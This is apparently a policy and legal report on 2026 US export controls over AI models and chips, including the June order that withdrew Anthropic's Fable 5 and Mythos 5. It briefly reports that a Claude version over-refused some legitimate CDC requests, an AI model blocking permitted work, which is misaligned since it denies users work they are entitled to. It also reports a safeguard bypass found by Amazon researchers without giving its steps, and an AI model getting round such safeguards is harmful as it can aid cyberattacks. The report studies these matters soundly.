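Lawyers call this use of the law novel for three reasons. The most basic is that Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as things it could control, but never a model as such. The act defines technology as information necessary for the "development, production or use" of something else, such as the drawings needed to build a jet engine. Mondaq points out that the letter didn't identify what Anthropic's models were necessary for. The regulations do list "models" as a form that technology can take, but that wording goes back to at least 1996 and can hardly refer to AI.

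The letter also treated access over a network as a release of technology, contrary to the three advisory opinions, which were still on the BIS website. An agency can change its interpretation, but companies had built global cloud businesses on the old one. If the new interpretation applied generally, any American firm that sells AI-based security tools to foreigners might need licenses.

The letter's scope is the hardest part to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including civilians in allied countries such as Canada. The analysis in Mondaq accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on that basis.

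A narrower theory, that a model's answer can itself be a controlled export, would be easier to defend. If a model writes a working program for breaking into a bank's network and sends it to a user in another country, the program might be controlled software or technology, and sending it might be an export under the traditional rules. This theory would justify limits on what a model tells foreign users about hacking, but it wouldn't justify blocking a foreign hospital from using the same model to summarise patient records.

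Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argues, among other things, that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress had granted it. This is a natural argument to make because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging a federal agency. A foreign ministry that lost access would probably have even less chance in an American court than a customer with an American business.

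### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote use of export-controlled items. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. WilmerHale noted on 18 November that it had not become law. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

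While the bill is pending, it weakens the government's case. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because the agency thought it needed the extra authority. Critics of the June letter can ask why BIS wanted a power that it now claims it already had. This suggests that BIS lacked the power but doesn't prove it, because legislators often pass laws to confirm a power that an agency arguably has.

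If the bill became law, BIS could control remote access to an item, but it would still have to show that an AI model is an item under the regulations. It can do this openly by placing a new technology in a temporary classification called 0Y521 and publishing the technical features that bring a product under control. Providers and their foreign customers would then know in advance which models need a license. An is-informed letter to one company doesn't give them that notice.

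### The data-centre rule of November 2026

In November 2026, BIS expanded its control of remote access to cover chips, but not models. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, so some rented time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers. The new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it gives, or will give, companies from the restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

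The limit is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance". BIS calculates the performance of one chip by taking the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, then multiplying by two and by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps per second on eight-bit numbers:

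2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The limit therefore allows a customer access to at most 757 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure, which comes to about 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer and faster B300, 223 chips are enough to exceed the limit. The Diffusion Rule had allowed each customer more than twice as much computing power per year without a license.

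The limit is low for training a frontier model but allows a lot of inference. At 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that once brought a model under classification 4E091. But Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on three eight-chip servers at four bits per parameter. A customer just under the limit could run about thirty copies, which might be enough for a ministry that wants to draft letters or search intercepted messages.

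BIS counts the chips across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites. American operators abroad are not exempt. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after it bought the chips, its owner needs a license at that point. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain one. BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, but a system that generates text doesn't qualify.

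A supplier to a foreign data centre has to find out who the data centre's users are. It must obtain information about the data centre's checks, including whether any users have owners from restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

The rule also applies beyond the direct user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers a customer from outside the restricted countries who trains models for a restricted-country company, helps to train them, or provides models to such a company. Suppose a Japanese firm rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to run a model for a bank in Beijing. The arrangement could require a license even though the bank has no direct access to the chips. An American provider that serves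 its models from data centres abroad also has to check whether its arrangements require a license.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Section 744.24 therefore does not apply to the simplest form of lending, in which a foreign government uses a model running in the United States. The June letter remains the clearest precedent for government control of such access, but the letter's legal basis is doubtful.

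The November rule also has a legal weakness. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to license computing services as such, given that the Remote Access Security Act hasn't passed. BIS has a stronger case than it did in June, since a chip is plainly a controlled item and BIS has long regulated what buyers do with exported goods. But it also claimed that a 2023 rule had already covered foreign data centres whose main remote user was a restricted-country company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable", because companies had openly done this business for years.

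### The five added countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. BIS considers chips sent to these countries especially likely to reach restricted buyers, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved organisations.

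Companies with American headquarters, and their subsidiaries, don't need this license for the five countries if the supplier reports the transactions to BIS monthly. If the Indonesian government wants a frontier model hosted in Indonesia, for example, an American cloud company that owns the site can bring in the chips without a license. If the government wants to own the machines, its supplier has to apply for one. The rule therefore favours the arrangement that leaves more control with the provider.

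BIS will decide applications case by case, considering the country's own export controls and how well its authorities cooperate with American enforcement. For countries that tolerate evasion, BIS mentions possible import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. A borrower government could thus lose access to chips for failing to police private data centres on its territory, even if its own ministries followed every condition.

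### Are foreign ministries covered?

The license requirement for the five countries applies to government buyers as well as private ones, because it depends on where the chips go. The data-centre rule is less clear about governments. In its summary, BIS refers to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but in its background explanation it refers to "an entity" headquartered there, which could include a ministry. Neither passage mentions governments.

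Iraq is on Katten's list of restricted countries. Suppose its health ministry wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Jordan. If section 744.24 covers rentals only by companies, the ministry's rental doesn't trigger it, but if it covers rentals by any "entity", the data centre's chip supplier needs a license. The rule's purpose supports the broader interpretation, since BIS says it wants to prevent military and intelligence uses, and governments run armies and intelligence services. Some law firms summarise the rule with "companies" and others with "entities", as Jones Day does in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so their summaries don't help much.

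A cautious supplier would treat the ministry as covered or ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. State-owned companies are a simpler case because they are companies however the rule is read. Older rules also explicitly cover military and intelligence bodies in several restricted countries.

Section 744.24 does not limit governments outside the restricted countries in their own use, but it could still affect them as hosts. The operator of a state-owned data centre in Riyadh, for example, would need American permission to rent spare capacity to a large Chinese developer.

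### Voluntary review and the threat behind it

The government can also influence foreign access without a formal order. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to work with the government on the release of frontier models. The administration has not published the framework for reviews under this arrangement, so a foreign government can't tell what officials look for or whether they consider foreign customers.

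Later that month, according to Mondaq, another developer showed its new models to the government before launch. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step toward a repeatable process. A foreign ministry left out of such a group would have no license denial to appeal, because the company formally made the decision.

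Companies are more likely to cooperate voluntarily when they know a compulsory order may follow. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, threatened to use export controls. The power to issue such an order belongs to the Commerce Department, though the Pentagon advises on license applications. But after June no provider could dismiss the threat, even if it believed it would win in court. A lawsuit can take years, and a frontier model may be outdated within months.

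It is also hard to predict who within the administration will be responsible for a rule. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it wrote that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. A borrower that has good relations with one department therefore can't assume that the others will agree.

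### China's powers over its own models

A government that licenses a model from a Chinese provider deals with a different export-control system. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers goods, technologies and services. The authorities can place temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years at a time. An exporter also needs a license for an unlisted technology or service if it knows, or the authorities notify it, that the export might endanger national security and interests.

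That last power resembles an American is-informed letter, but its wording fits remote access better. The law explicitly mentions services, so Beijing wouldn't have to argue that a chatbot's answers amount to a shipment of technology. It also applies when a Chinese company supplies a controlled item to a foreign person, wherever that person is. If the authorities refuse a license, the exporter can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final, so a Chinese developer can't bring a lawsuit like Legion LegalTech's.

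China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added technology for personalised recommendations and for voice-based interaction with AI. Both entries predate ChatGPT and don't clearly cover the weights of a large language model. But the episode shows that Beijing can expand the catalogue quickly when a foreign deal involves technology it wants to keep.

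These powers matter most for Chinese models that foreign governments use remotely and closed models that a company might install abroad. They matter much less for the open-weight models that have made Chinese developers popular. Beijing could forbid Moonshot AI from publishing the successor to Kimi K3, but it could not take back copies of K3 that foreign ministries had already downloaded.

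## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the clearest example so far of a home government withdrawing frontier models from foreign users. Officials wanted an American company to change its product, but customers worldwide lost the models for nearly three weeks.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable, which had stronger safeguards, to the general public and limited Mythos to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

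Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of those safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Senior officials spent roughly the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to take the models down.

Reports differ on how much time Anthropic had. Digital Today and NDTV both relay the same reporting by Politico, but Digital Today says the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models within 24 hours, while NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* says the persuasion lasted 24 hours. NDTV's version fits better with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), in which a source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday that gave the company 90 minutes. The talks therefore most likely lasted a day and ended with a 90-minute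 ultimatum.

The Anthropic source also complained that the government gave no details of the threat. But Fortune (2026) reports that in the calls after the ultimatum, Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. The company must therefore have known roughly what the concern was by that afternoon.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which imposed the license requirement "until further notice". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. By about 10 p.m. (9 a.m. Saturday in Jakarta), users had lost access to Fable.

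Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order exempted Americans and permanent residents but covered any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer in Boston could legally keep using Fable with a green card, but not on a temporary visa. Anthropic could not reliably tell such users apart in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

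### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's formal reason was the risk of diversion. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Amazon's finding helps explain the timing. Anyone could sign up for Fable, so a way around its safeguards might have given a hostile intelligence service abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its Mythos partners.

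Commerce Under Secretary Kessler later defended the decision before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. One told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had known a bypass was possible and had released the model anyway. Another blamed its "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, said that Amodei had refused to cooperate and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026), which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk"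 earlier in the year over its limits on military use. Amazon's report is enough to explain the order without that dispute, though bad relations probably made a compromise harder.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The flaws Fable found in the demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If those results are right, a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help without an American product.

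Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, which would mean that officials reversed their decision within three days.

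The technical evidence mostly comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its products back. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts from outside the company, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Still, Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a bypass that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The evidence suggests that the reported flaw was a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown, but it doesn't show that officials were wrong to worry about future flaws.

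### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places this letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives are 14 days apart.

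*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Some reports say the exemption was for Americans, while others say it included foreigners. Both are partly right, because a Canadian employee of an approved American bank could use Mythos but a Canadian bank could not.

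On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
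| 1 July | The general public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Anthropic knew who its Mythos partners were, so officials could approve them by name, but they could not do this for Fable's users.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming, and the flagged requests go to an older model instead.

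Anthropic also promised the government a larger role in future releases. When a new model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give selected government partners early access to it and its safeguards before a broad release. It will also quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and set aside computing power for government testing and research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is, based on how much ability the bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and find. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether the same flaw mattered.

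Lutnick's second letter mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so it's hard to know how much the classifier contributed to ending the controls and how much these wider promises did.

The US government still influenced who got Mythos after the license requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to other partners, including international ones. A foreign agency waiting for Mythos in July no longer faced a published legal barrier but apparently still needed the US government's agreement.

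### The customer lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal drafting and case management software, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. It had a contract for Fable and was building the model into its products. Because some of its developers work from Canada, the order would have barred part of the company even if Anthropic could have separated its users. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction to block its enforcement.

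Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *Way out of line*, Legion wrote that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had merely complied under threat of penalties. Legion disputed the Commerce Department's powers and argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, it also claimed that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive.

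*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. The court therefore never ruled on the claims or on the government's theory that remote access can be an export, and another administration could use that theory again.

The case also shows that a court works more slowly than an export order. Legion filed 11 days after the shutdown, which is quick for a lawsuit, and the government lifted the controls a week later. If the controls had stayed in place, Legion might have won an injunction, but it would have been without the model until then.

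### What foreign governments lost

The European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks and received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, but lost it days later because of the order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this and notes that the order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. When the government relaxed the order on 26 June, every organisation on its list was American. The list left out the EU, whose members include many of Washington's closest military allies.

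France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded to the order with a public warning. India and Britain also reacted, so concern extended beyond treaty allies. Chatham House, a British think tank, called the American approach volatile and expected it to push other governments towards cooperation within regions and among middle powers. Its analysts objected especially to cutting off foreign safety institutes, because fewer people could then study what the models can do.

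Most foreign users suffered less than these reactions might suggest. Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A health ministry that used an earlier Claude model to summarise patient records, for example, could have carried on. The order hurt most in cyber defence, where the EU had been about to get the newest abilities.

Foreign governments also had little say in ending the controls. Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department, American security executives wrote to Lutnick, and an American customer sued. On 18 June Lutnick also received questions from Rep. Liccardo's office in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which called the order a significant new application of export powers. A foreign ministry could complain through its embassy, but it had no formal role in the decision.

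### The dispute over British testing

A smaller dispute over an ally's access followed in September, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, the British institute that had helped test Fable before its launch. In October the White House was reported to have reversed the request.

Mythos 5.1 was not part of this dispute; the request to developers concerned later models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

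The British case was much less disruptive than the June order because it concerned a single institute and the public kept its access to existing models. But the request targeted cooperation that had looked fairly secure. Britain is a close ally, and AISI's testing of models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards also benefits Americans. If the White House can ask companies to exclude such a partner, a government without a treaty should not rely on good relations alone to protect its access.

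Such a request, like the voluntary reviews of new models, also leaves the excluded government with no order to challenge. The June letter, by contrast, named its legal grounds, and Legion could sue over it.

### How well withdrawal works

In June the government showed that it could stop worldwide use of a remotely hosted model within an evening. Anthropic cut off its users less than five hours after receiving the letter. Restoring access took 18 days of negotiation, and customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer than those who used Anthropic's own services. A borrower government should therefore plan for a sudden interruption of at least several weeks, even when both sides want to end it.

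The June order could not be applied narrowly because it depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic didn't collect. A provider that licenses a model to a named ministry would know which accounts belong to the ministry, so it could supervise them more easily and close them without affecting anyone else. Officials restored Mythos in a similar way, to a list of organisations they could name.

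Anthropic received calls for about a day before the letter came, but its customers had almost no warning. They also couldn't read the order until the press obtained it several days later. For a hospital or a tax office, the lack of warning could matter more than the legal dispute, because staff need time to move to another system and check that it works. Nothing in the June episode suggests that a foreign customer would get that time when officials believe they face a security threat.

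The order worked fairly well as pressure on Anthropic. The government got a new safeguard and promises of early access, although customers and allies bore much of the burden. Anthropic could end the controls by fixing a specific problem, and it had a strong commercial reason to do so.

A non-allied government might be in a very different position. If Washington objected to how a ministry was using the model, the ministry could perhaps change its behaviour and ask for access again, but no new classifier would help if the objection was to the government itself. Such a government would also lack many of Anthropic's advantages, including daily meetings with officials and support from American security executives and members of Congress. Neither the June order nor the British request was aimed at a government like this, so neither shows whether the threat of withdrawal would make one keep its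 promises.

The two cases also provide little evidence about the effects of long dependence. Almost nobody had built an essential service on Fable in three days. A government that had run its benefits system on a licensed model for two years would suffer far more from an 18-day shutdown and would probably make larger concessions to end it, though it would also have had two years to prepare a replacement. Anthropic controlled the servers throughout, so the cases don't show whether a provider could switch off a model running in a foreign government's own data centre.

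## What a licence to a government contains

Most customers of a frontier model accept the provider's standard terms, which give the provider a lot of discretion. One version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, lets the company "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access if it learns of a violation. A ministry that uses a model to help pay pensions needs to know more, such as who decides whether it has broken the rules and how long it would have to find a replacement.

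The provider and the borrower government can settle these points in a negotiated licence, but they can't settle what the home government will do, as the June 2026 order showed. The borrower therefore also has to look at the agreements that surround the licence.

### Three kinds of agreement

The licence is a contract between the government and either the provider or a cloud company that resells the provider's model. Either side can take the other to arbitration or court. A provider that wins may still be unable to collect, because states can often claim immunity from seizure of their property. A careful provider therefore asks for payment or a deposit in advance.

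The provider may also have made promises to its own government. Microsoft got American export licences for AI chips in the United Arab Emirates only after meeting conditions on cybersecurity and national security. A licensee isn't a party to such promises and may never see them, but they can require the provider to refuse certain customers and inspect certain sites. If the provider breaks them, its government can fine it or withdraw the export licence.

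The home government takes on commitments of its own only when it makes an agreement with the borrower government. Such agreements range from joint announcements, which either side can drop, to treaties, which are binding under international law.

A company's contract can't bind the home government, so a borrower that wants protection from a sudden order has to seek it elsewhere. An export license for the borrower would help only a little, because American rules let BIS revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. An act of Congress could do more, for example by requiring 90 days' notice before the Commerce Department ends a partner government's access. A treaty could contain the same promise, but a later act of Congress can override a treaty within the United States. Governments also usually insist on an exception for national security. The strongest protection would probably be a treaty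 that Congress also wrote into law, with a narrow definition of the emergencies in which notice isn't required.

The United States and the UAE already have a binding agreement of this general type for nuclear power. Their 2009 "123 Agreement", named after a section of US atomic energy law, sets the conditions for civilian nuclear cooperation, though individual exports still need licenses. The US government has offered less for AI. Chavez notes that the White House's science and technology office has not guaranteed partners uninterrupted access to the most advanced American AI, or a right to keep operating if US policy changes.

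### The Gulf deals and OpenAI for Countries

The UAE has all three kinds of agreement. The best known is between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs MGX. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, no government is a party to it. Microsoft (2024) described it as a binding agreement that gives assurances to the American and Emirati governments, both of which the companies consulted closely.

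Microsoft later listed the agreement's subjects as cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer identity checks. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which four researchers wrote after visiting the country in late 2024, cites press reports of more specific terms. The deal reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires it to ask Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. The surveillance ban matters in practice because, according to other reports CSIS mentions, G42 absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, an Emirati company involved in hacking and spying on journalists and activists.

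Microsoft's partnership with G42 involves frontier models as well as chips. By late 2025 Microsoft had licences to ship the equivalent of about 82,000 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, and was using its chips there to serve models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Copies of closed weights therefore probably run in the UAE, but on machines that Microsoft controls. Microsoft and G42 plan to start opening another 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion*.

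The government is also a customer itself. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a cloud to run government services.

Two months later, the American and Emirati governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 2026 as the date for the first 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus and describes Emirati investment in American data centres. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured category in its export rules. An Emirati official had complained to the CSIS researchers about the country's previous group, which also included Yemen and Pakistan. But the November 2026 chip rule still contained a separate licence requirement for the UAE.

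OpenAI's Stargate UAE project is on the same campus. OpenAI and its partners announced it in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. Humain also agreed to build a data centre with Elon Musk's xAI and to help xAI offer its Grok models across the kingdom.

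OpenAI for Countries extends well beyond the Gulf. About half of the 18 initiatives that Meinhardt and colleagues found involve Stargate data centres. Some partners give something other than money in return, as Iceland did by providing language data. OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK, which shows that a borrower can lose planned capacity for commercial as well as political reasons.

| Arrangement | Who made it | What the borrower's side gets | What is public |
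|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Two companies, with assurances to both governments | Chips in Microsoft's data centres and access to frontier models there | The subjects; some terms through press reports |
| US-UAE partnership, 2025 | Two governments | Mainly chips and data centres | Aims and headline commitments |
| Stargate UAE, 2025 | Companies, under the US-UAE framework | Local capacity that can run OpenAI's models | Partners and planned size |
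| Humain, 2025 | Companies, with US export licenses | Chips, data centres and access to Grok | Partners and chip limits |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI with governments and local companies | Remote access or in-country hosting | Mainly goals and partners |

As the parties have described them, none of these arrangements gives a foreign government its own copy of a closed frontier model's weights. The public descriptions also give much more detail about data-centre power capacity than about suspension of access, although suspension matters more to a ministry that depends on the model.

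### How providers choose government customers

Anthropic does not sell its models in some regions, including China. In September 2025 it extended this ban to organisations anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, no longer qualifies. But this ownership test is less useful for governments. A ministry has no shareholders, so the test can't show whether it works closely with Beijing. A ministry's contractor could also pass even if a Chinese company owned a large minority stake in it.

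Anthropic sometimes relaxes its usage limits for government agencies it accepts. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives five criteria: whether the model suits the task, what legal powers the agency has, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. The published example is foreign intelligence analysis, which includes finding human traffickers and covert influence campaigns, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The bans on censorship, domestic surveillance, weapons design and malicious cyber operations remain. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's risk scale, so they exclude its most capable models.

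Anthropic has allowed more in private contracts than in its published policy. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as a court later recorded. A foreign government therefore can't tell from the published policy what terms it might be able to negotiate.

An agency in an autocracy would do badly on the last of the five criteria, but it would not necessarily lose access. The criteria determine who gets looser limits, and an agency that fails them can still use the model under the ordinary rules. Anthropic's models, for example, are available through Microsoft in the UAE. OpenAI seems more willing to work with such governments directly. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, OpenAI has argued that partnerships with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal.

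### The clauses

The table lists what a licence would need to cover if the provider runs the model, either on its own servers or in the borrower's country.

| Clause | What would be a breach | Who could observe it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agencies | A body that isn't on the list uses an account | The provider, if it manages the accounts; otherwise the local operator | Close that account and leave the others open |
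| Permitted and forbidden uses | An agency asks the model to do something on the forbidden list | The provider, if it can read the prompts; otherwise the agency's staff and auditors | Block the use, then suspend the agency if it continues |
| No passing on of access | An agency lends its login or sends outputs in bulk to an excluded body | The provider may notice a shared login, but probably not shared outputs | Suspend the agency; end the license after repeated breaches |
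| Data handling | The provider keeps, moves or trains on data without permission | The provider's staff, or an auditor with access to its systems | Deletion, compensation and a right to leave early |
| Audit | Either side refuses to give records or entry that it owes | The other side, immediately | No new accounts, or no further payment, until the audit takes place |
| Staff vetting | Someone without clearance gets administrator rights | Whoever keeps the list of administrators | Remove the person, change the keys and review what they did |
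| Triggers for suspension | The provider suspends an agency for a reason that isn't in the license | The borrower, immediately | Restore access and refund fees |
| Notice | The provider cuts access without the agreed warning | The borrower, immediately | A fixed payment for each missing day |
| Continuity | The provider refuses to return data or ends help with the move too early | The borrower, immediately | The borrower pays for the move from the provider's deposit |

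The government can see most of the provider's breaches as soon as they happen, but the provider may never learn about the government's. This is one reason providers want broad powers to suspend access when they suspect a breach. How well a provider can detect misuse depends mainly on what it can log and read.

The list of agencies should name specific bodies, because "the government" could include the army and the secret police. It also has to name any contractors allowed to use the model. When the Pentagon demanded wider rights to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, it wanted them for its contractors and subcontractors too. A licence that covers contractors without naming them puts no real limit on who uses the model.

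Forbidden uses are easier to apply if the licence describes them as specific acts. An auditor can look for "ranking named people by political opinion", whereas the parties could argue about what counts as "repression". A model's safeguards can also block permitted uses that an agency has paid for. In 2025 a general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. A licence should therefore commit the provider to test the model on the permitted tasks.

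A promise to store all data locally is not enough, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad, as Chavez explains. The licence can require encryption with keys that only the licensed government holds, which limits what the provider can hand over. The Emirati company G42 told the CSIS researchers that foreign authorities could obtain data from its joint cloud with Microsoft but couldn't read it. Microsoft and Amazon offer European customers compensation if they disclose data in breach of the EU's data protection law, so a financial remedy is commercially realistic.

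The audit clause has to specify who pays and what the auditors will test. CSIS reports that US Defense Department contractors audit the Microsoft-operated G42 data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. G42 said it had adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government standard. The researchers saw nothing to contradict this, but wrote that many of the controls looked like standard commercial practice and that they couldn't judge them without technical details. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors.

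Vetting should apply to both sides. The provider wants to know who can administer its model abroad, and the government wants to know which foreign engineers can access its systems. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. A government can ask for limits on the provider's staff in return, as with Amazon's new European cloud, which is operated only by staff who live in the EU.

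In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave most of them six months to do so. Foreign users of Fable had almost no warning in June. Given the time allowed to US agencies, six months is a reasonable starting point for a continuity clause, at least for services that an agency has used for years. The clause should also cover the return of data, the prompts and test results that staff have built up, and technical help with the move.

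### The Pentagon's refusal

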